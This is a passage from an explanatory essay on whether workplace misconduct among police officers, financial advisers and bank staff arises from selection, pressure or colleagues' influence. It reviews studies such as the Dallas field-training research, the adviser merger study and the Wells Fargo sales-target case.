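Here *k* is the government wage and *f*(*A*) is what someone of ability *A* could earn in the private sector. *g*(*P*, *C*) covers the other benefits of the government job, which rise with a person's desire to serve the public (*P*) and willingness to be corrupt (*C*). Suppose the government pays 40, a company would pay 60, and a corrupt official can collect 30 in bribes. A dishonest graduate with no interest in public service gets 70 from the government job and takes it, while an honest one with the same ability joins the company. If good auditing cuts the bribes to 5, the dishonest graduate also joins the company, and the people who still apply to the government are mostly those who value the work itself.

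The Danish results fit this. Students who cared more about pay cheated more and were less interested in public service. The jobs students said they would choose at various wages implied that higher public pay would draw more dishonest candidates into government. Low public pay may therefore deter dishonest candidates in Denmark, though it would presumably deter few of them in a country where officials can supplement their pay with bribes.

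Neither study followed students into their jobs, so both measured preferences rather than who was hired. Two countries are also too few to establish that corruption explains the difference. Hanna and Wang mention an earlier study of 60 Indonesian students in which behaviour in a bribery game did not predict interest in government work. However, the players knew the game was about corruption and may have behaved better for that reason.

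### Police officers before and after they join

In a study by Guido Friebel and colleagues, which Gill and colleagues summarize, German police applicants were more trusting and more trustworthy in a trust game than high school students of about the same age. This gives some reason to doubt the common assumption that policing attracts aggressive or authoritarian applicants. However, the applicants played the game when they submitted their applications, and may have wanted to impress.

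Early studies of whether the job changes officers mostly compared people with different lengths of service. For *The Occupational Socialization of Policemen* (1976), Hadar gave attitude questionnaires to 670 sworn officers and 100 cadets. Cynicism was higher among officers with more years of service, up to a point, but somewhat lower among the longest-serving. Regard for the public followed the opposite pattern. Hadar took this as support for socialization. But she questioned each officer only once, so the longest-serving may have been less cynical because the most cynical officers had resigned in mid-career, not because those who stayed had mellowed.

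To avoid this problem, researchers have to follow the same people over time. The political scientist Zachary Oberfield did so for his 2014 book *Becoming Bureaucrats*, using surveys and interviews to track new police officers and welfare caseworkers from their first day to the end of their second year. He also trained and worked as a caseworker. The recruits' attitudes changed but remained strongly tied to the views and motives they had expressed at the start. Oberfield concluded that what bureaucrats become depends heavily on who applies and who gets hired.

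This finding is compatible with Van Maanen's view that policing changed almost everyone who entered it. Three recruits might score 2, 4 and 6 for cynicism on their first day and 4, 6 and 8 two years later. Their first scores would predict their later ones perfectly, which looks like selection, but the job would still have made each of them two points more cynical.

Whether people's values shape their choice of career, or change after it, may also depend on the occupation. Hadar describes a 1966 study by Underhill that followed students from their last year of college into the following year. Students in law, education and the humanities tended to choose careers based on values they already held, while those in medicine, engineering, physical science and business tended to choose a career first and have their values change afterwards. If that was right about business, it is a reason for caution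 in interpreting the Frankfurt study, which measured students' trustworthiness only before they started work.

The best evidence for selection in policing comes from comparing officers hired in strong and weak economies. When jobs are scarce, more people consider becoming police officers, and departments have more good applicants to choose from. *Business Cycles and Police Hires* (Saltiel and Tuttle, 2023) used records of full-time officers in Florida from 1985 to 2015 to compare those who joined the same agencies at different points in the business cycle. For each percentage point that unemployment was higher when they started, officers had 8 percent fewer complaints upheld by their own agency and 13 percent fewer disciplinary actions over their first five years, and were 5 percent less likely to be fired.

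Records of the state's entry exam support the explanation that better people applied when unemployment was high. More people took the exam in those years, and a larger share passed on the first attempt. Officers who had passed on the first attempt also had fewer complaints later. Agencies hired fewer officers when unemployment was high but did not seem to become pickier. Saltiel and Tuttle estimated that changes in agencies' hiring could account for only 15 to 30 percent of the effect.

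An officer who joined in a recession entered the same department, with much the same veterans, as one who joined in a boom, so police culture can't easily explain the difference in complaints. Teaching could still have played some part, because a department that hires fewer recruits can assign them only to its best trainers. The study also shows only that selection makes some difference, since an 8 percent fall in complaints leaves most of them to be explained by something else.

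### Financial advisers who keep their careers after misconduct

In finance, researchers can track sorting after misconduct because American financial advisers have public disciplinary records. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, collected these records for about 1.2 million people registered between 2005 and 2015. They counted regulatory and criminal offences, customer disputes that ended in a settlement or an award, and departures from a firm after allegations. The median payment to customers was $40,000.

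About 0.6 percent of financial advisers had a new case of misconduct in a given year, and 7.3 percent had a record of it. Of current advisers with a record, 27 percent had more than one offence. If misconduct were spread randomly among advisers, the figure would have been about 2 percent. Advisers with a record were around five times as likely as the average adviser to have a new case, even compared with others at the same firm in the same county and year. These advisers shared an employer and a local market, so the difference between them probably comes largely from something individual, such as their character, habits or clients.

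Firms were fairly strict with offenders, but the industry as a whole was less so. Their figures for the year after a case of misconduct can be compared with those for advisers who had no misconduct that year:

| One year later | After misconduct | No misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| At the same firm | 52% | 81% |
| At another firm in the industry | 21% | 10% |
| Out of the industry | 27% | 9% |

After misconduct, 48 percent of advisers left their firm, and 44 percent of those who left found another job in the industry within a year. In total, nearly three-quarters of offenders were still working as advisers a year later. The 48 percent figure partly reflects how misconduct is defined, because leaving a firm after allegations itself counts as misconduct.

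The firms that hired offenders tended to be smaller, paid almost $15,000 a year less and already employed more advisers with misconduct records. Firms with more misconduct were also less likely to dismiss an adviser for a new offence. Egan and colleagues call this "matching on misconduct". Almost one in five advisers at Oppenheimer & Co. had a record in 2015, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors.

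Matching like this can look exactly like learning. Imagine two firms with 100 advisers each, 10 of whom will cheat wherever they work. The strict firm catches and dismisses nine of its ten. The tolerant firm hires all nine, and nine of its honest advisers move to the strict firm. The tolerant firm now has 19 cheats and the strict firm has one. Although no adviser had influenced another, a researcher would correctly find that advisers with dishonest colleagues were far more likely to be dishonest, that misconduct at the tolerant firm had risen, and that its newcomers soon behaved like its veterans.

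Following advisers when they move doesn't completely solve the problem. An adviser with a clean record may join a tolerant firm because he already plans to sell unsuitable annuities and knows that nobody there will mind. His first offence would then come after the move, and it would look as if he had learned from his new colleagues. Egan and colleagues also found that misconduct was about 37 percent more common at firms where an owner or executive had a record of it. Such executives could be setting a bad example, hiring people like themselves or setting targets that nobody can meet honestly.

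### Misconduct without a teacher

A quota puts pressure on people to break rules when they can't meet it honestly. Suppose a bank employee must sell eight products a day, but her customers want only five. She can persuade people to buy things they don't need, invent sales or risk losing her job. She could think of inventing sales without learning it from a colleague. Police officers who must write a certain number of tickets face a similar problem on a quiet street.

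Opportunity can tempt even people who are under no pressure. Police officers who search drug dealers' flats, unlike those who check parking permits, are sometimes alone with uncounted cash. Financial advisers have more opportunity where customers are less able to spot a bad deal. Egan and colleagues found more misconduct at firms that served ordinary retail clients and in counties with more older residents and fewer college graduates. They suggested that some firms specialize in serving customers who don't know that disciplinary records exist.

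Supervisors also influence which pressures and temptations workers face by assigning their work. If the bank employee's colleague at the next branch has wealthier customers who want eight products a day, that colleague can meet the same quota honestly. Hadar found that officers' attitudes varied with the kinds of incidents they dealt with, such as violent crime or family disturbances, and with bad experiences of courts and superiors. A department that sends its youngest officers to its hardest districts may therefore change their attitudes in ways that look as though they were learned from colleagues.

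### Wells Fargo's sales targets

Wells Fargo was one of the largest banks in the United States, and for years its managers tried to sell each household as many products as possible. Their slogan was "Eight is great", although the average household had only about six products. Branch employees had sales targets, and managers checked their progress closely, in some places several times a day. Employees who missed their targets could lose bonuses or their jobs.

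Many employees met the targets by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. Some briefly moved a customer's money into a new account to make it look active, and others invented email addresses to enrol people in online banking. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to two federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles. It had dismissed about 5,300 employees over roughly five years. The first estimate of potentially unauthorized accounts was around 2 million, which the bank later raised to about 3.5 million.

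A few dishonest recruits can hardly explain misconduct on this scale. The investigation by the bank's independent directors, published in April 2017, found that misconduct increased as the goals became harder to meet, and that the employees involved blamed pressure from managers more often than the chance of a bonus. Most gained little from a fake account beyond keeping their jobs.

The bank dropped its product sales targets on 1 October 2016. That month, customers opened 44 percent fewer new checking accounts than in October 2015, and credit card applications fell by half. A fall would be expected if the targets had been producing unwanted accounts. But the bank was also in the middle of a national scandal, which must have put off many potential customers, and staff without targets probably put less effort into legitimate sales too. The fall therefore can't be used to estimate how many of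 the earlier accounts were fake. That would require comparing the number of unauthorized accounts before and after the change.

Targets alone can't explain some features of the case. The dismissals amounted to about 1 percent of branch staff a year. Many others must have cheated without getting caught, but some employees with the same targets refused, complained or quit. The directors' investigation found that the problem was worse in some regions, including Los Angeles and Arizona, where senior managers were especially insistent about sales.

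Employees also seem to have taught one another. Los Angeles sued the bank in 2015, and the city's complaint listed employees' slang for their methods. "Pinning" meant issuing a bank card and setting its PIN without the customer's permission, and "sandbagging" meant delaying a customer's request until it would count towards a later target. Thousands of people would hardly have invented the same names for these tricks, even if each had discovered the tricks under pressure. The targets gave employees a reason to cheat, and colleagues probably helped them learn the methods sooner and think of cheating as normal.

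### Bad apples, bad cases and bad barrels

Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño tried to weigh these influences in a 2010 meta-analysis of 136 studies of unethical choices at work. They divided the predictors into "bad apples" (personal characteristics), "bad cases" (features of the particular decision) and "bad barrels" (features of the organization).

Personal characteristics, the nature of the wrongdoing and the organization all mattered. People were more likely to choose unethically if they were willing to manipulate others for their own gain, thought that right and wrong depended on the situation, or believed that they had little control over what happened to them. Sex and age were much weaker predictors. People were less likely to do wrong when the harm was serious, likely and close to them, and when they thought others would condemn it. Unethical choices were more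 common in organizations where everyone looked after themselves, and less common in those with a strong ethical culture. Enforcing a code of conduct was associated with better behaviour, but merely having one made no detectable difference after controlling for other features of the organization.

The analysis makes it hard to explain misconduct by character or circumstances alone. It is less useful for deciding between teaching by colleagues and rival explanations, because the "barrel" includes both what colleagues teach and what managers reward. Many of the studies asked employees to describe their organization's climate, and if Schneider is right, employees who reported a selfish climate may have been describing the people who work there. Some studies measured what people said they would do in an imaginary situation, which may differ from what they do at work.

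### What screening applicants can achieve

If selection explains much of the misconduct in an occupation, employers should be able to reduce it by choosing better recruits. The simplest way to screen applicants is to check their past conduct. The Mollen Commission found that New York's police department often did this too late.

Figures from Egan and colleagues give a rough estimate of what such a rule might achieve among financial advisers. They imply that about 2.8 percent of advisers with a record offend in a given year, compared with about 0.4 percent of those without one. Of 100,000 advisers, about 7,300 have a record, and about 200 of them would offend, along with about 400 of the advisers without a record. If every firm refused to employ anyone with a record and replaced them with typical clean advisers, the total would fall from about 600 to 425, or roughly 30 percent. That reduction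 would be well worth having, but most of the misconduct would remain, and about 7,100 people who would not have offended that year would lose their careers.

Screening people before they have a record is harder. The evidence on ability tests is mixed. In Florida, officers who passed the entry exam the first time behaved better. In India, however, the link between cheating and wanting a government job did not vary with students' ability, so Hanna and Wang concluded that hiring the most able applicants would do little to change corruption. Direct questions about honesty seem less promising. The nurses' answers to questions about bribery predicted neither their absences nor their dice totals, and an applicant who wants a job can easily guess the right answer. The dice task worked better, but applicants would soon learn its purpose if employers started using it.

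An employer could also raise pay to attract better applicants, but the evidence conflicts. Policing in Florida attracted better recruits when it paid well relative to other jobs, while the Danish students' answers suggest that higher pay would bring more dishonest people into government. The Danish answers were hypothetical, and Danish public service already attracted honest people who cared less about money. A department that struggles to fill its posts, by contrast, has to take almost anyone who applies.

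### How the explanations combine

Suppose that an employer measured how many fake accounts two kinds of employee opened each month under two kinds of target, with these invented results:

| | Realistic target | Impossible target |
|---|---|---|
| Scrupulous employee | 0 | 2 |
| Employee inclined to cheat | 1 | 8 |

Suppose an employee who is inclined to cheat has an impossible target and opens eight fake accounts. A realistic target would have prevented seven of them, and hiring a scrupulous person instead would have prevented six. These add up to 13, more than the eight opened, because most of the accounts needed both the person and the target. It therefore makes no sense to divide the eight into a share due to each. Colleagues could complicate this further by showing a scrupulous employee a trick she would never have thought of.

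Over time, one cause can also lead to another. Impossible targets drive out people who refuse to cheat, so a bank that keeps such targets for ten years will end up with a staff more willing to cheat. Those who stay become managers, train new employees and hire people who seem likely to cope with the targets. If the bank drops the targets, misconduct may fall at once, but some employees will keep cheating out of habit. Conversely, a government that makes bribery harder may attract more honest applicants a few years later.

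To separate the explanations, a researcher needs to vary one factor while holding the others constant. A bank could test recruits' honesty before they start, assign them to branches at random and lower the targets at some randomly chosen branches. If the test predicted who cheated in every branch, that would support selection. If cheating fell wherever targets were lowered, with the same staff, that would point to pressure. If recruits with similar scores and the same targets behaved differently depending on who sat beside them, their colleagues would be the likely cause, as long as the branches were alike in other ways, such as their customers' wealth.

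No bank is likely to run this experiment, but parts of it sometimes happen by accident. Recessions in Florida changed who applied to the police while the departments stayed much the same, and Wells Fargo dropped its sales targets while most of its staff stayed on. Cases where the job stays the same and only the colleagues change are harder to find, because supervisors and workers usually have some say in who works with whom.

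## Whether colleagues cause misconduct

A police trainer in Montgomery told Rizer that violent trainers produce violent rookies. Testing that claim requires recruits who had no say in which trainer they got, and a record of what they did once they were on their own. Researchers have found a few settings close to this in policing and one in finance, where mergers gave people coworkers they hadn't chosen. Some found strong influence and others little or none, and much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in what they measured.

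### Why similar colleagues are weak evidence

If officers at one station commit three times as many violations as officers at another, they may have influenced one another. But like-minded officers may also have gathered there, as financial advisers with bad records do at tolerant firms, or the station may cover a nightclub district.

Following the same officers over time doesn't solve the problem, because officers can influence each other simultaneously. If two partners start leaving shoves out of their reports in March, researchers can't tell from the records which of them started it, or whether both did it because a new sergeant didn't check the reports.

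Economists often describe this situation with the *linear-in-means model*, in which a person's conduct depends on the averages of the group:

*yᵢ* = *a* + *bȳ* + *cxᵢ* + *dx̄* + *uᵢ*

- *yᵢ* is the misconduct of person *i*, and *ȳ* is the group's average misconduct.
- *xᵢ* is something about the person that affects misconduct, such as a taste for risk, and *x̄* is the group's average of it.
- *a* is the starting level of misconduct, and *c* is the effect of the person's own taste for risk.
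- *b* is the effect of colleagues' misconduct, which is the peer effect most people have in mind.
- *d* is the effect of what colleagues are like, whatever they do. Officers who love risk might drag a cautious partner into more confrontations without ever breaking a rule themselves.
- *uᵢ* is everything else, including conditions the whole group shares, such as the nightclubs.

In 1993 the economist Charles Manski showed that a researcher who observes only people and their groups can't separate *b* from *d*. He called this the *reflection problem* because it resembles watching a person and their mirror image move together and trying to tell which one causes the movement.

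The algebra is short. Leave *u* aside, and assume the group is large enough that one person hardly changes its average. Averaging the equation over the group gives *ȳ* = *a* + *bȳ* + (*c* + *d*)*x̄*. Solving this for *ȳ* and putting the result back into the first equation gives:

*yᵢ* = *a*/(1 − *b*) + *cxᵢ* + [(*bc* + *d*)/(1 − *b*)]*x̄*

The researcher can estimate *c* and the whole expression in square brackets, but many combinations of *b* and *d* produce the same value for that expression. If *c* is 1 and the bracket also comes out at 1, all of these fit the data equally well:

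| Effect of colleagues' misconduct (*b*) | Effect of what colleagues are like (*d*) | Value of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

A department that stops one officer's misconduct will also improve his colleagues' conduct if *b* is 0.5, but not if *b* is 0. In the second case, moving him to another station might improve their conduct. If the group shares conditions that the researcher hasn't measured, even the bracket will be wrong.

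Researchers can better test whether colleagues cause misconduct when a worker's colleagues change for reasons unrelated to the worker, such as random assignment. Measuring the colleagues' conduct before they met the worker also helps, because the worker can't have influenced it then.

### The multiplier, and how to misuse it

If *b* is above zero, employees' responses to each other amplify anything that directly increases their misconduct. Suppose a new sales target would by itself lead each employee in a branch to open four fake accounts, and *b* is 0.5. Each employee then opens two more in response to the others' four, one more in response to those two, and so on, for a total that approaches eight. In general, the direct effect is multiplied by 1 + *b* + *b*² + *b*³ and so on, which equals 1/(1 − *b*) as long as *b* is less than 1.

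| *b* | Multiplier, 1/(1 − *b*) | Fake accounts per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 4.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 8.0 |
| 0.8 | 5.00 | 20.0 |

The multiplier also works in reverse, so a bank that dropped the target would prevent eight fake accounts per employee instead of four.

A study of London's Metropolitan Police, described below, found that a 10 percent increase in colleagues' past misconduct raised an officer's later misconduct by 8 percent. Economists call this ratio of percentages, 0.8, an *elasticity*. It would be a mistake to put 0.8 into the formula and conclude that every act of police misconduct leads to four more.

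One objection is that *b* compares amounts, while an elasticity compares percentages. Suppose an officer's colleagues have 10 cases per 100 officers a year, and officers like him have 5. With an elasticity of 0.8, a 10 percent increase among the colleagues (one extra case per 100 officers) goes with an 8 percent increase among officers like him (0.4 of a case per 100). So *b* is 0.4 and the multiplier is 1.67.

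The formula also assumes that colleagues keep reacting to one another until their behavior stops changing, but the London figure links earlier misconduct to later misconduct. Even if *b* were 0.8, the total effect after two rounds of reaction would be only 2.44 times the initial push (1 + 0.8 + 0.64), and by then some of the group would have transferred. The 8 percent may also include reactions to what the colleagues were like, which belong in *d* and don't multiply in the same way.

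### Dallas recruits and their first trainers

The most convincing police study relies on how Dallas assigns recruits. In *The Effect of Field Training Officers on Police Use of Force* (American Economic Review), Adger, Ross and Sloan asked whether recruits whose trainers had often used force went on to use more of it themselves. Their earlier working paper of the same title (2023) describes the method at length.

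The Dallas police department sends each recruit to one of seven divisions according to where it needs staff, and commanders there choose the recruit's trainer. The commanders told the researchers that they did not consider recruits' characteristics or academy performance, and the records support this. Of the 521 recruits in the published version, 293 had trainers who used force more than average and 228 had trainers who used it less. Recruits in the two groups were almost the same age (32.1 and 31.9 on average), and women made up about 18 percent of each group. Within a division and an academy cohort, recruits' characteristics did not predict how forceful their trainers were.

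The department kept no historical list of which trainer each recruit was paired with, so Adger and colleagues assumed it was the senior officer who most often arrived with the recruit at emergency calls. To check these pairings, they looked for the overtime that trainers can claim for paperwork and found it for 390 of the 411 pairs in the working paper.

They then measured how forceful each trainer had been before meeting the recruit. Starting from 3.9 million emergency calls received between January 2013 and July 2019, they estimated how often force occurred on the trainer's earlier calls compared with similar calls, adjusting for the patrol area, the type and urgency of the call, the number of officers present, and the time. Without these adjustments, an officer who worked nights in a violent area would have looked aggressive just because of his assignment.

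Force is rare, so a few incidents can make an officer look extreme by chance. To deal with this, Adger and colleagues pulled each estimate towards the average by multiplying it by:

*σ*²(between officers) / [*σ*²(between officers) + *σ*²(within officer)/*N*]

*N* is the number of calls the officer answered. One variance measures real differences between officers, and the other measures random variation in one officer's calls. With figures close to those in the working paper, the formula keeps about a third of the measured difference from the average for an officer with 200 earlier calls, and about four-fifths for an officer with 2,000.

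The final step was to see how often the recruits' own calls ended in force after training:

force = *θ* + *β*₁Λ + *β*₂*X* + *ε*

Here Λ is the first trainer's earlier force rate and *β*₁ is its effect on the recruit. *θ* stands for the recruit's division and cohort, so the researchers compared only recruits whom the department could have assigned to the same trainers. *X* covers details of the recruit and the call, and *ε* is the unexplained variation. There is no reflection problem, because the trainer's record was complete before the recruit arrived.

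### What the recruits did later

In the working paper, a trainer who was one standard deviation more forceful raised a recruit's later use of force by 12 percent after all the adjustments. Northeastern University's *Police recruits learn a lot from their field training officers* puts the increase at 14 to 18 percent in the published version. After training, recruits used force on about 1.16 of every 1,000 calls, so an increase of that size would bring this to between 1.32 and 1.37.

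In the working paper, one standard deviation was 138 percent of the average rate, so a trainer one standard deviation above average used force more than twice as often as average. Northeastern's article is therefore misleading when it attributes the increase to trainers who are even slightly more likely to use force. If the effect is proportional, a trainer who used force only 10 percent more than average would raise a recruit's use of force by less than 1 percent.

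The working paper's main result was also somewhat fragile. Adger and colleagues randomly matched recruits with other eligible trainers from the same division 1,000 times, and 80 of these random assignments produced a result at least as strong as the real one. The published version has more recruits and firmer estimates. With every adjustment included, its estimated effect over the two years after training was about three and a half times its standard error.

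In the working paper, the effect lasted at least two and a half years. After that it seemed to weaken, but few recruits had worked long enough for this to be certain. Recruits who quit don't seem to explain the result. In the published data, 67 left within two years, and their trainers had been about as forceful as everyone else's.

Recruits in Dallas have three trainers, each for seven weeks, and then return to the first for a final three weeks. Adger and colleagues put all three trainers into one calculation. Dividing their estimates by the average rate of force gives:

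| Trainer | Change in recruit's use of force per standard deviation | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| First | +13% | +1% to +25% |
| Second | −4% | −16% to +9% |
| Third | +2% | −9% to +13% |

Only the first trainer had a detectable effect. Dallas officers had told the researchers to expect this, because the first trainer introduces the recruit to real police work. But the first trainer also spends more weeks with the recruit than the others do and conducts the final evaluation, so recruits may have been adapting to the person who would decide whether they passed. The estimates are also imprecise enough that the third trainer's effect could be as large as the estimate for the first, so later trainers may matter too.

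### What passed from trainer to recruit

Forceful trainers differed from others in ways that could explain why their recruits used more force, even if they never taught them to. For example, they tended to make more arrests, so their recruits might simply have become busier officers. But the effect remained when Adger and colleagues controlled for trainers' arrest rates, response times and time spent on calls, and when they controlled for trainers' age, sex and race.

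The researchers counted force against every officer present, whoever had used it, so a trainer's use of force could have been counted against a recruit who still worked with them. Leaving out the 16,562 calls where a recruit and their old trainer worked together again made little difference. Adjusting for the recruit's usual partner after training reduced the effect somewhat, but recruits may have chosen those partners because of what their trainers had taught them.

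The evidence suggests that the result doesn't just reflect forceful trainers teaching recruits to report force more diligently. Adjusting for how much the trainers wrote in their own incident reports made little difference, though it should have weakened the result if diligent reporting explained it. The effect was also similar for force with a weapon such as a firearm or a Taser, which is harder to leave out of a report. However, the records didn't give the type of force for 70 percent of incidents.

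Surprisingly, the effect was no larger for recruits who had been present when force was used during their training than for the others, though there were only 98 of them, about a quarter of the total. If recruits learned from their trainers, many must have learned from something other than seeing force used. Trainers could have passed on a way of approaching people, or an idea of how much backchat to tolerate. Stories may have helped too. Matthew Ross told Northeastern University that he had met 30-year veterans who could still repeat their trainers' one-liners.

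### Force is not the same as misconduct

Dallas officers must report any force beyond handcuffing someone who complies, including takedowns, pressure points, pepper spray and pointing a gun at a person. Much of this force is lawful, and some of it protects people. A recruit who uses more force may therefore be breaking rules or handling dangerous calls that a timid officer would have left to others.

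The records don't show whether force was justified, but the arrests give some indication. In the working paper, recruits with more forceful trainers made 3 to 5 percent more misdemeanor arrests and 3 to 7 percent more arrests that prosecutors never filed as cases. They didn't make more felony arrests or more arrests that led to a filed case. In the published version, they also used force more often in encounters without an arrest. If forceful trainers had taught recruits to catch dangerous people, the extra arrests should have included more serious ones. However, prosecutors decline to file cases for many reasons, so an unfiled case doesn't prove that an officer did anything wrong.

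The study supports a weaker version of what the Montgomery trainer believed. A trainer who uses twice the average amount of force would have recruits who use about 9 percent more than average. If those recruits became trainers, their own recruits would use less than 1 percent more. So one violent trainer can't keep a tradition going for generations of recruits through first assignments alone.

Field training could still have a large effect, because the researchers could detect only differences between trainers. If every trainer in Dallas tells recruits to forget the academy and back up a partner's story, all the recruits learn it equally, and comparing them would not reveal the effect. Van Maanen's claim that patrolmen pass a shared outlook from one generation to the next could be true even if it hardly mattered which patrolman a recruit rode with.

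### Complaints in Dallas and London

Before the force study, Ryan Getty, John Worrall and Robert Morris used Dallas records to estimate that 26.5 percent of the variation in recruits' later misconduct allegations was related to their field training officers. That figure measures how far recruits' records clustered by trainer, whatever the reason, so it is not evidence of a much larger effect than the force study found. As Adger and colleagues point out, the earlier study did not test whether a trainer with more complaints causes a recruit to get more.

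Shared districts could explain part of the clustering, because Dallas recruits stay in their original division and sector for a year of probation after field training. The force study reduced this problem by comparing calls in the same patrol area.

Edika Quispe-Torreblanca and Neil Stewart studied recorded misconduct among about 35,000 officers and staff of London's Metropolitan Police from 2011 to 2014. People there often change work groups, which gives them new colleagues with a different history. According to the summary in *Peers and police peer misconduct* (Mitchell, 2019), moving officers with a record of misconduct into a group made their new peers more likely to commit misconduct.

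Quispe-Torreblanca and Stewart estimated the 8 percent figure using *instrumental variables*, a technique that relies on something that changes colleagues' misconduct and affects the officer only through that change. The estimate is reliable only if that second condition holds, and nobody can test it fully. For example, managers might send officers with bad records to groups that already have problems and might have got worse anyway.

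The effect in London is about nine times as large as the one in Dallas, with elasticities of 0.8 and roughly 0.09. Part of the gap may be real, since a recruit spends only a few weeks with one trainer, while an officer works with a whole group every day. But the London records depend on colleagues and supervisors noticing and reporting misconduct. One case might lead a supervisor to watch the whole group more closely, which would raise recorded misconduct even if nobody's conduct changed.

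### Networks in Chicago

In a 2019 study, criminologist Marie Ouellet and colleagues mapped the connections among 8,642 Chicago officers, each named in more than one complaint. They treated two officers as connected if the same complaint named both. Officers were more likely to get a complaint of excessive force if a larger share of the officers accused with them had a history of such complaints.

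This is what one would expect if officers learned from the people they got into trouble with. But identifying colleagues by shared complaints leaves out partners who behave well together and includes officers who just happened to answer the same call that went badly. The officers it links may also have sought each other out because they liked the same style of policing. Using six years of Chicago complaints, George Wood, Daria Roithmayr and Andrew Papachristos found that race and seniority strongly predicted which officers were named together.

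Linda Zhao and Papachristos used a similar network, built from complaints made between 2000 and 2003, to study police shootings. Officers who shot at civilians were often "brokers", who connected groups of officers that otherwise had little to do with one another. If bad habits simply spread within close groups, one might expect the shooters to be in the middle of those groups. Brokers may work with many people because they belong to mobile units that get sent to dangerous calls, in which case their network position reflects their assignment more than their colleagues' influence.

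### A null result from the same city

Cohen Simpson and David Kirk used a better measure of who works with whom, taken from records of which officers answered the same emergency calls in Dallas. They tested whether officers were more likely to commit misconduct after routine work with colleagues who had done so before. They found no convincing evidence of this, and called their results "non-trivial null findings" in the title of their article.

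A null result can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too weak to find one. Misconduct cases are rare, so a study could easily miss a modest effect. The force study had about 1,400 instances of a recruit attending a call that ended in force, and its estimates still had wide ranges. But if misconduct spread between Dallas patrol officers as readily as the London figure suggests, Simpson and Kirk would probably have seen some sign of it.

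Their result is compatible with trainers having a real effect. An officer with 15 years' experience who answers a burglary call alongside a colleague has little reason to copy him, because the colleague doesn't grade him and they may hardly speak. But the result counts against the idea that ordinary contact is enough to spread misconduct.

### When an academy classmate gets hurt

Colleagues can change an officer's conduct without teaching him anything. Justin Holz, Roman Rivera and Bocar Ba studied how Chicago officers behaved after a police academy classmate was injured on duty. A lottery had determined who attended together, so recruits hadn't chosen their classmates. In the week after the injury, these officers were 7 percent more likely to use force. They were also more likely to injure suspects and to receive complaints about neglecting victims or violating constitutional rights.

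Holz, Rivera and Ba attribute this change to emotion. It was concentrated in a short period and did not significantly reduce the officers' own risk of injury. If a colleague's injury had taught them that the job was more dangerous than they had thought, the change should have lasted and might have helped to protect them. Fear or anger seems a simpler explanation, though officers could also have drawn a sensible lesson and then forgotten it.

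This finding shows that a peer effect can occur without learning. The injury changed other officers' conduct, but no one had passed on a norm or a rationalization. A researcher who looked only at the first week might have mistaken the change for learning. The Dallas effect was still visible after two years, so it is harder to explain by mood.

### Commanders in New York

Superiors can also influence officers. Law Officer's *Officers Use of Force in NYPD Precincts Tracks Who Is in Command* (2026) describes a study by Jesper Asring Hansen and Jonas Krogh Madsen of all 77 New York precincts from 2003 to 2020. New York moves its precinct commanders after about two years on average, partly to prevent corruption. Of the 432 commanders Hansen and Madsen identified, 40 percent had led more than one precinct, so the researchers could check whether use of force rose or fell when particular commanders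 arrived or left.

Commanders accounted for 6.8 to 13.2 percent of the variation in force recorded during street stops, after allowing for the precinct and the period. One of the measures covered only stops that produced no arrest, weapon or contraband, where force is harder to justify. The estimate from civilian complaints was 13.7 percent, but the researchers gave it little weight because later tests were inconclusive. About 60 percent of the variation in commanders' records on force was unrelated to their effect on the number of stops, so commanders did more than increase the number of stops.

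A commander typically oversees 200 to 300 officers and can hardly teach each of them how to behave, but he can change what gets rewarded, who supervises whom and which complaints get followed up. The study is therefore at least as consistent with the view that the job produces misconduct as with the view that colleagues teach it. It also shows a risk in comparing work groups, since a new commander can change a whole group's conduct at once.

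### Financial advisers with new coworkers

Stephen Dimmock, William Gerken and Nathaniel Graham used mergers between financial firms to separate coworkers' influence from sorting. An adviser who wants to cheat can normally look for a firm that tolerates it, but when two firms merge and their branches combine, advisers get coworkers whom neither they nor their branch manager chose.

*Is Fraud Contagious?* (2018) compared branches of the same merging firm. For example, a firm with offices in Cleveland and Des Moines might buy a rival with offices in both cities, where the rival's Cleveland advisers have several past cases of misconduct and its Des Moines advisers have none. After the merger, both original offices have the same owners, policies and pay, so if misconduct rises more in Cleveland, the new coworkers are a plausible cause.

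Advisers became more likely to commit misconduct if the coworkers they gained in the merger had a history of it. In an article for managers, Dimmock and Gerken put the increase at 37 percent for an adviser who met a new coworker with a history of misconduct. The effect was stronger between demographically similar people, which fits influence because people tend to spend more time with colleagues who resemble them. A change in head-office policy would have affected everyone in the branch, regardless of how similar they were to their new coworkers.

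They also estimated a multiplier of 1.59, which means that each case of misconduct would lead to 0.59 more cases on average. This corresponds to a *b* of about 0.37. Like the London figure, the multiplier depends on the assumptions that advisers respond to coworkers' current misconduct much as they respond to coworkers' past records, and that the group stays together until the effects have finished spreading.

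Some doubts remain about the cause. The newcomers may have brought in an unsuitable investment product that honest colleagues then sold without realizing what was wrong with it. A complaint about one adviser may also encourage customers of the same branch, or their lawyers, to look for more misconduct. But sorting, which was the main reason to doubt that bad advisers influence one another, can't easily explain the result.

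### Why the results differ

| Setting | Whose influence | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, force | First field training officer | Calls ending in force | 12 to 18 percent more per standard deviation |
| Dallas, allegations | Field training officers | Misconduct allegations | 26.5 percent of variation related to trainer |
| Dallas, emergency calls | Officers on the same calls | Misconduct | No convincing effect |
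| London | Members of a work group | Recorded misconduct | 8 percent more when peers' misconduct is 10 percent higher |
| Chicago, complaints | Officers named in the same complaint | Complaints of excessive force | Positive association |
| Chicago, injuries | Academy classmates | Force | 7 percent more for about a week |
| US financial advisers | Coworkers gained in a merger | Misconduct records | 37 percent more |

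Three of these studies used records from the same police department and each reached a different answer, so differences between cities can't fully explain the disagreement.

The relationship between colleagues probably matters most. A field training officer teaches and grades a recruit and sits beside him all shift. Financial advisers in the same branch can see one another's methods and earnings for years. The officers in Simpson and Kirk's study might have been connected only by responding to a police call at the same address.

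The timing of contact also matters. A recruit in his first week has few habits and doesn't know what is normal, which would explain why the first trainer has the clearest effect. The financial advisers are an exception, since many had long careers behind them when their firms merged. But the merger put them in a new situation, and people in a merger look around to see how things will work.

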